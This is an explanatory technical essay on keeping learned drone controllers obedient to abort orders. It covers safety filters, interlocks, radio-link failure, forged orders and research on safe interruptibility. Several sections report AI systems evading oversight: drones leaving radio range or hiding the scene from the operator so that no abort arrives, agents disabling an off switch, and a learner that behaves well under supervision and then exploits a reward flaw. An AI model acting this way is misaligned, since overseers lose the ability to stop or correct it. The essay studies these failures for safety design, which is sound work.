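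Abrupt switching can wear out equipment or make a vehicle jerk back and forth between controllers. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* by blending the original command with a backup manoeuvre. A number λ sets the backup's share, from 0, which leaves the original command unchanged, to 1, which gives the backup full control. This share grows as the aircraft nears the edge of its safe set. If the policy commands constant speed and the backup commands 10 m/s² of braking, an equal mix produces 5 m/s² of braking. They have flown this system on a modified F-16 fighter.

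A designer can combine these mechanisms. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force research programme on learned satellite control that had 14 safety constraints to enforce. The programme used barrier functions where possible and switching for limits, such as fuel use, that did not fit them. An armed drone could likewise use a barrier function to control its approach and a latched switch to respond to the abort order.

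### Where to put the rule

The designer can put the rule inside the policy's software, after the policy, or in separate hardware on the weapon release. The choice determines which components have to work for the veto to hold:

| Location | Components that must work | Components that can fail without breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mask inside the policy's software | The record of the order, the list of forbidden actions and the code that applies it | The network's learned scores |
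| Filter after the policy | The record of the order, the sensors, the model of the vehicle and any backup controller | The whole policy |
| Interlock on weapon release | The interlock's receiver, wiring and switch | The policy, the filter and the flight computer |

All three also depend on the operator and the radio link, since none can respond to an order that never arrives.

Putting the mask inside the policy lets the policy train with the same choices it will have in operation. But the mask's safety then depends on code that engineers may change whenever they retrain the policy. If a new version has a second command that releases the bomb, and nobody adds it to the mask's list, the mask will let it through.

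A filter placed after the policy checks the command the vehicle is about to carry out, whatever produced it. According to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, engineers therefore don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when they change the main controller, and verifying it doesn't get harder as that controller grows more complex. This is a strong argument for a filter when the policy is a neural network that engineers retrain often. However, a filter depends on more equipment than a mask does, because it needs accurate measurements of position and speed to brake at the right distance.

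An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of an elevator whose doors cannot open while it is moving. On a drone, an interlock could prevent the bomb rack from receiving power while an abort is in force. A separate receiver could open a relay, an electrically operated switch, to cut that power when an abort order arrives. If the relay closed only while it received a regular signal that no abort was in force, a broken wire or failed receiver would also block the release.

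The interlock needs the fewest working parts of the three and does the least. It can keep a bomb on the rack without any information about the drone's speed or what the policy is about to do, but it cannot turn the drone away or recall a bomb that has already fallen. On the vehicle closing at 200 m/s, an interlock could keep the fuze unarmed, but the vehicle would still crash into the target. A drone that carries bombs could have an interlock for the release and a filter for its movements, so that a fault in the filter would not by itself release a weapon.

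### Training a policy with a filter

Training a policy with a filter can make the policy more dangerous if the filter is later removed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to train a policy with a shield, a filter that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The training algorithm can penalize the policy for proposing an unsafe action, or it can give that action the reward earned by the safe replacement. The second method doesn't penalize unsafe proposals, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid them. Even a penalty may not eliminate them, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

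The satellite programme's learned controllers also came to rely on the filter to get them out of risky states unless each intervention reduced their reward. Penalising each intervention can therefore teach the policy to behave safely by itself, which provides some protection if the filter fails.

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained simulated pendulums and small drones with both a hard constraint and a reward penalty. A backup controller took over whenever the predicted next state was unsafe, and each takeover reduced the reward by 100. Policies trained with one of the two main algorithms never triggered the backup controller during evaluation. A Lagrangian method that enforced the same safety condition only on average violated it at rates of up to 35%. All the tasks involved keeping a system near a known balance point, where the safety proof applies,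 so they were easier to make safe than an attack on a moving target.

The designer should penalise the drone for trying to release a weapon during an abort, not for receiving the abort order, which RLIF would penalise.

### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model acts by writing tool calls, which are commands that another program carries out, such as sending an email or running a script. A mask corresponds to a restriction on the model's output that prevents it from writing a forbidden call. A filter corresponds to a program that checks each call before running it, and an interlock to an access key outside the agent's control that the operator can revoke. Checking calls one at a time is difficult because a script can have the same effect as a forbidden call without resembling it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri,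 2026) studied a similar problem in simulated cars. Some of the commands to the cars were safe for driving but skipped a required checkpoint or led into a restricted area. Monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults. A monitor that predicted the effect on the whole journey had a detection rate of 59% and raised the share of successful journeys from 44% to 73%. A language-model agent can also pass a point of no return, for example by sending an email, which nobody can reliably recall. To preserve a veto, the checking program would have to hold the message long enough for a person to read it and object.

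## How do hard constraints fail?

An attack can still go ahead after an abort order even when the mask, filter or interlock works exactly as designed. For example, the rule might not cover the way the drone attacks, or the drone might measure its own speed wrongly. Most of these failures have a known remedy, but each remedy has a drawback.

### Attacks the rule leaves out

Suppose the drone's mask blocks the bomb release while an abort is in force, but no rule forbids ramming. Ramming the target earns the usual 10 for destroying it, minus 4 for the lost drone, for a total of 6. Breaking off earns 0, so the policy with the highest reward rams the target after an abort order.

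The designer can forbid ramming too, but she may miss other methods. A hazard analysis makes the search more systematic. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, applied one to a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network steers an uncrewed wingman into formation with a piloted aircraft. Analysts using this method draw a diagram of every controller and what it commands, then ask how each command could be unsafe. For an abort order, the answers might include:

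| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The ground station crashes before sending the order |
| Given in the wrong situation | A forged order calls off an attack that troops depend on |
| Too early or too late | The order arrives after the bomb has left the rack |
| Ends too soon or lasts too long | The drone's computer restarts, loses the record of the order and resumes the attack |

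The test plan also includes safeguards besides the filter. Safety trips disconnect the neural network if the aircraft leaves a restricted flight envelope, and an onboard safety pilot, which an armed drone does not have, can take over at any time.

Another remedy is to write the rule about the outcome. While an abort is in force, the drone might have to stay at least 500 m from the target and do nothing that helps a weapon hit it. That rule would forbid ramming, but a monitor can enforce it only by predicting where each command will lead. In driving simulations by Tsai and Hariri, a monitor that checked mission rules against the car's current situation detected 41% of the faults. Journeys succeeded no more often than without a monitor, because it often intervened too late.

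### Wrong measurements and wrong models

A vehicle closing on its target at 200 m/s needs 2,000 m to stop if it can brake at 10 m/s². If its speed sensor reads 5% low, the filter uses 190 m/s and starts full braking only 1,805 m from the target. The vehicle then hits the target at 62 m/s. If the sensor is accurate but damaged brakes deliver only 9 m/s², it hits at 63 m/s.

The designer can add a margin for both errors. The filter would then treat a reading of 200 m/s as a possible 211 m/s, assume the weaker brakes and start braking at about 2,460 m. At constant speed, the operator's last chance to abort would come 2.3 seconds earlier, even on the many flights where the sensor and brakes work perfectly.

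Choosing the margin is difficult because the largest errors are rare. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested a filter that predicted a small drone's movement with a simplified model and allowed for errors up to a fixed bound. On the real drone, the largest error they measured was 0.1267, in units that combine position, speed and angle. Because outliers had pushed up that figure, they set the bound at 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations. This was a sensible choice, but it meant the filter's guarantee no longer covered the largest errors they had measured.

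Engineers can also train a neural network to estimate which states are safe, which helps when a vehicle is too complicated for an exact calculation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested this on a simulated car in two tasks. A filter that relied directly on the network's estimate allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two training methods without a filter. Another filter, which simulated the backup manoeuvre before allowing each command, had no violations in five training runs on each task, but it relied on an accurate simulation and on the car's ability to stop safely.

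### Constraints that conflict

Hard constraints can fail when no command satisfies all of them. Suppose a drone is flying at 100 m/s along a corridor 1,500 m wide, between two zones it must not enter, when it receives an abort order that requires it to turn back. Its sideways acceleration is limited to 10 m/s², so its tightest turn has a radius of 1,000 m, and turning back takes 2,000 m of width. The drone cannot obey the order without entering a forbidden zone. A filter that searches for a command satisfying both rules finds none, but the software must still send a command to the motors.

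The designer can rank the rules. If the abort order ranks above the rule against entering the forbidden zone, the drone turns back through the zone. That may be the right choice if the zone exists to limit noise and the wrong one if it marks a neutral country's border.

She can also soften a rule, letting the filter break it by an amount δ, called slack, at a price. A squared price makes the filter break the rule slightly even when it could obey, just as a squared penalty leaves some overrides. A price of cδ avoids this if c is large enough. Suppose the policy commands an acceleration of 5 m/s² and the rule requires −5 or less. The filter then chooses the δ that minimises

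(δ − 10)² + cδ

The slack is zero once c reaches 20. For commands between −10 and 10 m/s², c must be at least 30 to rule out unnecessary slack.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened their constraints with both kinds of penalty so that the filter always had a solution. They attribute the violations that remained when training with the filter in simulation, about 0.22% of steps, to this softening. Softening turns a hard constraint into a penalty, but the filter still applies that penalty after training ends.

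The remaining option is to prevent the conflict. If the drone enters the corridor at 86 m/s or less and keeps to one edge, it has room to turn around. The filter has to slow the drone before any order arrives, using a safe set calculated for both rules together. At the lower speed, the drone spends longer in the corridor, where the enemy can shoot at it.

### Orders that come too late

A filter can preserve the ability to abort only up to the point of no return, but the designer can sometimes move that point closer to impact.

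Ignoring air resistance, a bomb dropped from 2,000 m falls for about 20 seconds. With a two-second delay in the link, an abort comes too late if a bus appears in the last 22 seconds before impact. Dropping from 500 m cuts the fall to about 10 seconds and that period to 12, but the drone has to fly within range of more guns. A guided bomb with its own data link, such as StormBreaker, can accept an abort in flight, but it needs a working receiver and somewhere harmless to land.

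### Loss of the radio link

If the link fails during an attack, rules about received orders don't determine what the drone should do, so the designer has to choose a default. The drone can continue the attack, hold in a safe place until contact returns, or return to base.

Suppose again that the operator would abort 30% of attacks, and that terrain or equipment faults cut the link in 2% of missions before she can send an order. In the 20 missions per thousand that lose the link, drones that continue would make six attacks she would have stopped, while drones that return would abandon 14 she wanted. Returning is the better default if an unwanted attack is more than about 2.3 times as bad as an abandoned one. That is almost certainly the case for a weapon used near civilians, but it may not be for a system that shoots down missiles, because the crew it protects can die if it abandons an interception.

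An enemy with a jammer can cut the link in every mission instead of in 2% of them. If the drone stops when it loses contact, the enemy can call off any attack by jamming it. If the drone continues, jamming doesn't save the target but does stop the operator from aborting, so the drone will hit the bus even if she orders it not to.

A jammer has an advantage when it is closer to the drone than the ground station is. Received radio power falls with the square of distance, so a jammer 5 km from the drone is 400 times as strong at the drone as a ground station transmitting at the same power from 100 km away. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency reduce this advantage but add weight and expense.

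| Default | Short outage | Lasting jamming | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Attacks even if the operator objects | Attacks even if the operator objects | The operator loses the veto |
| Hold | Waits, then follows the operator's decision | Circles until fuel runs low | Fuel, and exposure to enemy fire |
| Return | Abandons the attack | Abandons the attack | Lost attacks, and a predictable route home |

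Holding works well when the drone returns after a set time. If ordinary outages are exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 seconds, only about 2% last longer than two minutes. A drone that waits two minutes before returning would therefore avoid abandoning most of the attacks that terrain interrupts, though a jammer could still make it leave. The drone should wait somewhere it recently had contact, since circling near the jammer would prolong the outage.

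If the drone stops when it loses its radio link, an enemy can stop attacks by jamming. That is a military disadvantage, but jamming cannot make the drone attack anything. Stopping also means that the drone in the four-number example can no longer earn a reward of 9 by leaving radio range. Continuing would defeat the purpose of the veto, because the drone could carry out an attack that the operator is supposed to be able to stop when she has no way to stop it.

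Either way, the drone has to detect that the link is down. It can't infer this from silence, because under a veto silence normally means that the operator has no objection. The ground station can send a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, to confirm that the link works and no abort is in force. Suppose it sends two a second and random noise destroys 5% of them. If the drone declares the link lost after three missed signals in a row, it will do so wrongly in about 13% of ten-minute attacks. Waiting for five reduces that to about one attack in 2,800 but delays the response by another second, in which a vehicle at 200 m/s covers 200 m. Terrain and jamming destroy signals in bursts, so real figures would be worse.

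A link can also fail in only one direction. The drone may keep receiving the heartbeat while the operator watches a frozen picture of an empty street. The ground station should therefore stop sending the heartbeat when its video is out of date, so that the drone switches to its default even though its receiver still works.

### False and forged orders

An enemy who understands the radio protocol may send a fake abort order instead of jamming the link. The usual defence is a message authentication code. The ground station uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from each message, and the drone repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. An attacker who makes 1,000 guesses a second at a 32-bit tag has about one chance in 7,200 of succeeding in ten minutes. With a 64-bit tag, the chance is about one in 30 trillion.

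Authentication doesn't stop an attacker from recording a genuine message and sending it again later. A replayed abort order makes the drone give up a target, but a replayed heartbeat is more dangerous because it can hide the loss of the link. Each message therefore needs a counter or time stamp inside the part that the tag protects, and the drone has to reject old messages.

These checks also reject some genuine orders. If noise flips one bit in a thousand, about 18% of 200-bit messages arrive damaged and fail the check. Sending each order five times reduces the chance that all copies fail to about one in 5,000, if the errors are independent. Orders sent with an outdated key also fail, so a soldier on the ground may be the first to see the bus but be unable to stop the attack because her radio still has yesterday's key.

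The designer could accept weaker proof for an abort order than for a heartbeat or the cancellation of an abort. Wrongly accepting an abort loses an attack, while wrongly accepting a cancellation could kill the people the operator was trying to protect. If the drone already stops when it loses contact, a nearby enemy can stop it by jamming the link, so weaker checks on abort orders add less risk than they seem to. They still add some, because forging a message takes less power than jamming a link, and one transmitter could recall a whole fleet.

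### Filters that intervene too often

Margins for error, cautious defaults and readily accepted abort orders all stop some attacks that did not need to be stopped. Suppose one attack in 1,000 requires the filter, and the filter also intervenes by mistake in 5% of the others. The crew would see about 50 mistaken interventions for each useful one. A crew under fire might reasonably switch the filter off, and it would then be unable to stop the one attack that required it.

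Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) write in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that existing run-time assurance designs are well known to be overly conservative and can in principle still allow violations. They use reinforcement learning to find a switching rule that keeps the main controller in control as much as safety allows.

Uncomfortable interventions could plausibly lead people to disable a filter. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) studied 83 people driving in a realistic racing simulator. A conventional filter left the driver alone until the last moment and then took over completely, while the paper's own filter used a barrier function to make smaller corrections earlier. Drivers reported more control, comfort and satisfaction with the smoother filter, which was at least as robust. However, people's reactions in a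 racing game are weak evidence about what a weapon crew would do.

A barrier function intervenes more smoothly than a last-moment filter, but it generally keeps the vehicle inside a smaller safe set. The armed drone would therefore slow down even on attacks that nobody will abort. The designer could instead make the filter impossible to disable, but then a fault in it could ground the weapon when the crew needs it. A compromise is to let a second person authorise switching it off, and to record the reason.

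### Policies that depend on the filter

Training with a filter can also produce a policy that depends on the filter to obey, as the satellite programme found. With a perfect filter, the four-number drone in radio range earns 7 on average whether its policy obeys or commands an attack every time. Subtracting even a small amount for each blocked command makes the obedient policy earn more.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested how often real training produces such dependence. (Nathaniel Hamilton, the lead author, is not the colonel who told the drone story.) They trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They compared two training algorithms, four kinds of filter and several ways of combining the filter with training, using ten random seeds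 for each combination. They then ran every trained policy 100 times each with and without the filter.

These are success rates for docking with one of the algorithms, PPO, and a filter that simulated a backup manoeuvre:

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
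| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

On the pendulum, the same algorithm and type of filter produced no dependence, with or without a penalty. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always risks dependence, but that whether a particular policy becomes dependent is largely chance. A penalty made dependence less likely. Their docking penalty was only 0.001 for each step in which the filter intervened, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, and they left larger penalties to future work.

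A policy can depend on its filter even if its success rate barely drops when the filter is removed. In 2D docking, policies trained without a penalty, using a filter based on a formula for the safe set, succeeded 85% of the time with the filter and 83% without it. But without the filter, they broke the speed limits on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run, compared with about one step for policies trained with the penalty. A designer who tests an armed drone without its filter should therefore count overrides as well as completed missions.

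With PPO, the method that recorded the filter's correction as if the policy had chosen that action did much worse than the others. On the pendulum, its policies lasted all 200 steps with the filter but only about 65 without it.

The best method overall, judged by performance without a filter, was to train without one and penalise violations. That is useful advice for a policy that will run without a filter, but it doesn't show that a weapon should run without one.

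### Penalising the size of the correction

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a penalty that depends on how far the filter has to change a command:

reward in training = task reward − α (policy's command − filter's command)²

A command that is far from safe therefore receives a larger penalty than one that is nearly safe. They combined this penalty with filtering during training and with starting every episode from a safe state. The task was to fly a simulated drone around a figure eight in five seconds, with a maximum return of 250. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points.

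| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

The version with α = 1 had the highest return with the filter, but it lost 85% of that return when the researchers removed the filter. The version with α = 10 flew equally well on average without the filter, and its return with the filter was less than 2% below the highest. Reducing dependence on the filter therefore sacrificed little return in this task, but a designer who tested the drone only with the filter would have chosen α = 1.

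All versions broke constraints when they flew without the filter, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. The squared penalty may partly explain the violations, because it almost disappears for small corrections. A fixed penalty for each blocked command would suit an abort order better, since any attack during an abort is a serious mistake.

Filtering also made training safer and reduced the number of steps the policies needed, though each step took about five times as long. Without the filter, the drone broke a constraint on 67% to 83% of training steps in simulation. In five flights of a real drone, training with the filter at α = 1 raised the return by 20% over training with no filter or penalty, and by about 1% over training with a well-chosen penalty for violations.

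### Keeping the filter after training

Later work mostly accepts that the policy depends on the filter and keeps the filter in place. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not reduce final performance if the policy trains and operates with it. A perfect filter blocks every command that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set and changes no other command. Every safe policy remains available, and a policy gains nothing by issuing unsafe commands, so the best policy with the filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the rule. The proof assumes that the system starts in a safe state and that neither its dynamics nor its reward changes over time. It does not cover how the policy behaves without the filter.

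Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend this to contests between robots. They trained four-legged robots to run past each other to a touchdown line, and a robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Their filtered policies had the highest win rates in simulation against eight other safe learning methods. They also prove that an opponent cannot exploit such a policy, provided both sides have perfect filters and restrict themselves to safe moves. The proof therefore does not cover an enemy willing to crash an aircraft into the drone.

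*FAITH* (2026) trains the filter and the policy at the same time. The policy's reward contains no safety term, so training does not directly discourage it from proposing unsafe commands. The filter learns from stored experience that includes earlier unsafe and near-unsafe moments, which helps prevent the kind of forgetting that Saunders and colleagues found in Pong.

A learned policy does not always become dependent on a filter that stays in place. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a simulated drifting car heavily at first and less as training went on, although the paper illustrates this with only three episodes. Haroon and colleagues found a benefit from their filter. When they disabled it along with its penalty, their simulated small drone strayed further from its intended state and needed new commands every 0.22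 seconds on average instead of every 0.28.

An armed drone should keep the filter, but its policy should also learn to obey abort orders without it. Suppose the filter fails on one abort order in 10,000. A policy that obeys only because of the filter would then disobey one order in 10,000. A policy that obeys 99% of orders by itself would disobey one in a million, if the two failures are independent. They won't be independent if both components read the same record of the order, since one corrupted entry would disable the filter and mislead the policy. A separate receiver for the filter would remove that shared weakness, but an enemy could still jam the radio signal that both receivers need.

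## Does obeying the abort stop the system from preventing it?

No, a drone that obeys every abort order can still get more reward by making sure that none arrives. In the four-number example, its expected reward is 7 if it stays in radio range and 9 if it leaves first. These figures are the same whether a huge penalty or an interlock that cuts power to the bomb rack enforces obedience. Both methods take effect only after an order arrives, and a drone outside radio range never receives one.

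Enforcing obedience is what creates this incentive. A drone with no penalty for overrides attacks whatever the operator says and earns 10 in range, so it has no reason to give up 1 by leaving. Once the penalty passes 3.33, staying in range and overriding earns less than 9, and leaving becomes the best choice:

| Penalty for an override | Best return in range | Return after leaving | What the drone does |
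|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | Stays and ignores orders |
| 3 | 9.1 | 9 | Stays and ignores orders |
| 5 | 8.5 | 9 | Leaves |
| 11 or more, or a hard constraint | 7 | 9 | Leaves |

In general, an obedient drone gets a higher expected reward by leaving if the chance of an abort order multiplied by the reward for the target is greater than the reward lost by leaving. If leaving loses it 1 point, the drone leaves when it estimates the chance of an order at more than 10% for an ordinary target worth 10 points. For a missile launcher worth 50, the threshold is 2%.

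If the drone can see the street, it will lose contact selectively. Suppose half of all targets stand in crowded streets, where the operator would abort 55% of attacks, and half in empty ones, where she would abort 5%. She would still abort 30% overall. In an empty street, staying in contact earns 9.5, so the drone stays. In a crowded street, staying earns only 4.5, so it leaves. The operator then gets an abort order through in just 2.5% of missions, and the drone obeys all of them. In another 27.5%, she would abort the attack but can't reach the drone. The log shows that the operator rarely aborts and that the drone always obeys when she does. An investigator would have to compare the link losses with what was in the street to notice the pattern.

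### Requiring a live link

The designer can make leaving the link's range worthless by forbidding the drone to attack without a live link, which is also the safer default when a link fails by accident. That rule guarantees that an order can get through, but not that the operator has a reason to send one. Suppose a camera angle that hides the street takes 1 off the reward for extra flying and cuts the chance of an abort order from 30% to 5%. The drone's expected reward is then 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, against 7 for showing her the street. A faster approach that also takes 1 off the reward, but makes half of her orders arrive too late, gives 8.5 − 1 = 7.5. Any trick that takes 1 off the reward is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an effective order by more than ten percentage points.

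The designer can give the operator a camera that the policy doesn't control and set a minimum time between showing her the target and releasing the weapon. These are good rules, but each blocks only one way of preventing an abort, like the penalties in Hamilton's story. A more general remedy would be to keep the drone from learning, through abort orders, that contact with the operator lowers its reward.

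### Safe interruptibility

A learning system is safely interruptible if it learns neither to avoid nor to seek interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduces the idea with a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, ignoring the time spent going out, so the robot has an incentive to stay indoors even though its owners still consider the outdoor work more important.

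Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. When somebody presses the button, the robot follows an interruption policy, such as "stop moving". The policy it actually carries out is

θI × (interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (learned policy)

where I is 1 if the conditions for an interruption hold and 0 if they don't, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. The learned policy is safely interruptible if, as training continues and θ rises to 1, it approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the robot again.

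The probability θ has to start below 1 because otherwise the robot might never try the interrupted actions and learn their value. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, with its constant set to 1, the robot would still ignore one interruption in 100 after visiting a situation 10,000 times, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable in an armed drone.

Whether a system learns from interruptions depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both add the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next, but they calculate that value differently:

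- Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the next state, whether or not the system takes it.
- Sarsa uses the value of the action the system actually takes next.

Suppose a filter replaces "attack" with "break off" in the 30% of missions with an abort order, and the reward includes no penalty when it does. For a drone in range, Q-learning values staying at 10 because it uses the value of the best next action, which is attacking. Sarsa values staying at 7 because it averages over the actions actually taken. Leaving is worth 9, so the Q-learning drone stays and the Sarsa drone leaves.

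Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in environments with finitely many states if the system keeps trying every action in every state. They also show that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, using a counterexample that resembles the drone. With a discount factor of 0.5, the best uninterrupted behaviour is worth 2, but interrupting it at least half the time reduces that to 1.75 or less. An alternative that avoids interruption is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to prefer it. Sarsa avoids this problem if it is changed slightly to estimate future reward using an action drawn from the learned policy instead of the action the interruption imposed.

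Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an idealised agent, which learns to behave well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. Their result is a counterexample to the view of some writers that any sufficiently intelligent system will resist being switched off. It shows only that such resistance isn't inevitable, because the agent is too demanding for any real computer to run.

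### What safe interruptibility costs the drone

A penalty for overriding the abort removes Q-learning's indifference. Suppose the drone's state records that an abort is in force, and attacking then carries a penalty of 1,000. The best action in that state is to break off, which is worth 0. Q-learning therefore values staying in range at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and the drone leaves. The same happens if the algorithm considers only the actions a mask permits.

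To keep the drone indifferent, the designer would have to let it keep valuing an attack during an abort at 10. Such a drone never learns to obey by itself. It tries to attack after every abort order and relies on the filter to stop it, and penalising blocked commands was meant to prevent that dependence. Because a filter can fail, it seems better for a weapon to keep the penalty and use the live-link rule to deal with the incentive to leave.

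An indifferent drone also has no incentive to protect the link. If flying behind a ridge saved fuel worth 0.5, the drone would value that route at 10.5 and staying in range at 10. It would fly behind the ridge, though not to escape the operator.

### The off-switch test

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) compared algorithms in a small simulated warehouse. The system had to walk through a corridor to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. One square in the corridor had a 50% chance of freezing the system for the rest of the episode, which could last 100 steps. A button off the direct path disabled this interruption, so the system could earn the most by detouring to press it.

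They trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which adjusts a policy directly using its own recent experience, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, was indifferent to interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted.

The result for Rainbow depended on recording the action carried out during an interruption, not the one the policy had proposed, and Leike and colleagues changed their program to do this. If the software recorded "attack" when the filter had made the drone break off, the drone would learn that attacking in range sometimes earns 0. Its estimate would fall from 10 to 7, and it would leave.

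In this test, only a random event interrupted the system, and the system could prevent the interruption only by using the button. The test therefore supports the theory about learning from interruptions but provides little evidence about a system that could influence a human's decision to interrupt.

### Which algorithms learn to avoid interruption

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the theory to any process that changes a policy's action before it takes effect, including filters, human interruptions and damage to the machine. They distinguish two ways a system can gain by avoiding such changes. It can move to states where changes are less likely, as the drone does by leaving radio range, or adopt a policy that doesn't trigger them, such as one that looks harmless to an overseer. As a real case, they cite the experiments by Saunders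 and colleagues, in which a system learned to produce inputs that fooled the network blocking its actions.

They compared four algorithms on a version of the off-switch test and two other tasks. The algorithms were Q-learning; ordinary Sarsa; Virtual Sarsa, a corrected version of Sarsa that uses the learned policy's own next action; and evolution strategies, which vary a whole policy and keep the changes that raise its total reward.

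In the whisky task, the system could drink from a flask on its way to a goal. Drinking earned a small reward but made most later actions random, so the system took longer to reach the goal.

In the oversight task, the system chose whether to do a job in simulation or in reality. Both versions had a flaw in the reward, and exploiting it earned 1 instead of 0 in simulation and 3 instead of 2 in reality. If the system chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real job, and the system received −3.

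| Algorithm | Off switch | Whisky | Oversight task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Left it alone | Drank it | Chose reality, was caught (−3) |
| Virtual Sarsa | Left it alone | Drank it | Chose reality, was caught (−3) |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Disabled it | Avoided it | Exploited the flaw in simulation (1) |
| Evolution strategies | Disabled it | Avoided it | Behaved well in simulation, exploited the flaw in reality (3) |

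Each algorithm behaved the same way in all 100 of its training runs on the oversight task. Virtual Sarsa was less stable on the off-switch test, where individual runs fluctuated between leaving the switch alone and disabling it.

Evolution strategies found the highest-reward policy, which passes the supervisor's check and then does what the check was supposed to prevent. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa preferable despite their low scores, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. By the same reasoning, a drone that openly tries to attack during an abort test is preferable to one that obeys in tests and evades orders on missions, provided a filter blocks the attempt.

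The whisky results show a drawback of ignoring interruptions. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions also ignores those caused by damage. A drone trained this way might fly through gunfire that jammed its rudder, because it would estimate future reward as if the rudder still worked. The designer can avoid this by having the software treat aborts and damage differently. When the abort filter intervenes, the software should record the action carried out, which keeps the interruption out of the learned values. When the rudder jams, it should record the action commanded, so that the drone learns what the damage does.

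Leike and colleagues had explained algorithms' different responses to interruptions by whether they learn from the policy they are following, as Sarsa and A2C do, or can learn about a different one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns from the policy it is following but still ignores interruptions. According to Langlois and Everitt, the response depends on the algorithm's objective. An algorithm that maximises the reward actually received takes interruptions into account, while one that calculates values as if its own choices always took effect ignores them.

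This is a problem for a designer who wants to use PPO, which many of the filter experiments used, because PPO adjusts the policy directly, as A2C does. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Recording the corrected action, which works for Q-learning, also performed poorly with PPO in the pendulum experiments by Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues.

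### Penalising the override or the order

The designer can also change what the drone earns when it receives an order and obeys. So far this has been 0. If she adds an amount k, the expected return from staying and obeying becomes 7 + 0.3k:

| Amount added for an obeyed order | Return in range | What the drone gains from |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Leaving range (3.5 more) |
| 0 | 7 | Leaving range (2 more) |
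| 7 | 9.1 | Staying, but also from cheap ways to prevent orders |
| 10 | 10 | Staying, with or without an order |
| 15 | 11.5 | Staying and provoking orders |

The first row is a penalty for being aborted, like the one in RLIF. The drone can avoid it by choosing attacks the operator won't want to stop, but it can avoid it equally well by hiding the street from her. A penalty for overriding applies only if the drone attacks after an order, so once the penalty is large enough to make the drone obey, increasing it further doesn't make leaving any more attractive.

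A reward of 10 for obeying an abort order exactly offsets the lost target. Stuart Armstrong proposed this kind of compensation and called it utility indifference. The reward has to match what the drone would otherwise have received. If it stays at 10 when the target is a launcher worth 50, the drone's expected reward is 38 if it stays in range and 49 if it leaves. If the reward for obeying is too high, the drone gains from being ordered to abort and might fly towards buses to prompt an order.

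### The off-switch game

Compensation makes the drone indifferent to an order, whereas the off-switch game gives it a reason to want one. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start from a robot that is trying to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot has a possible action with value U to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. A rational human lets the robot go ahead if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative. The robot's gain from waiting is therefore

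E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

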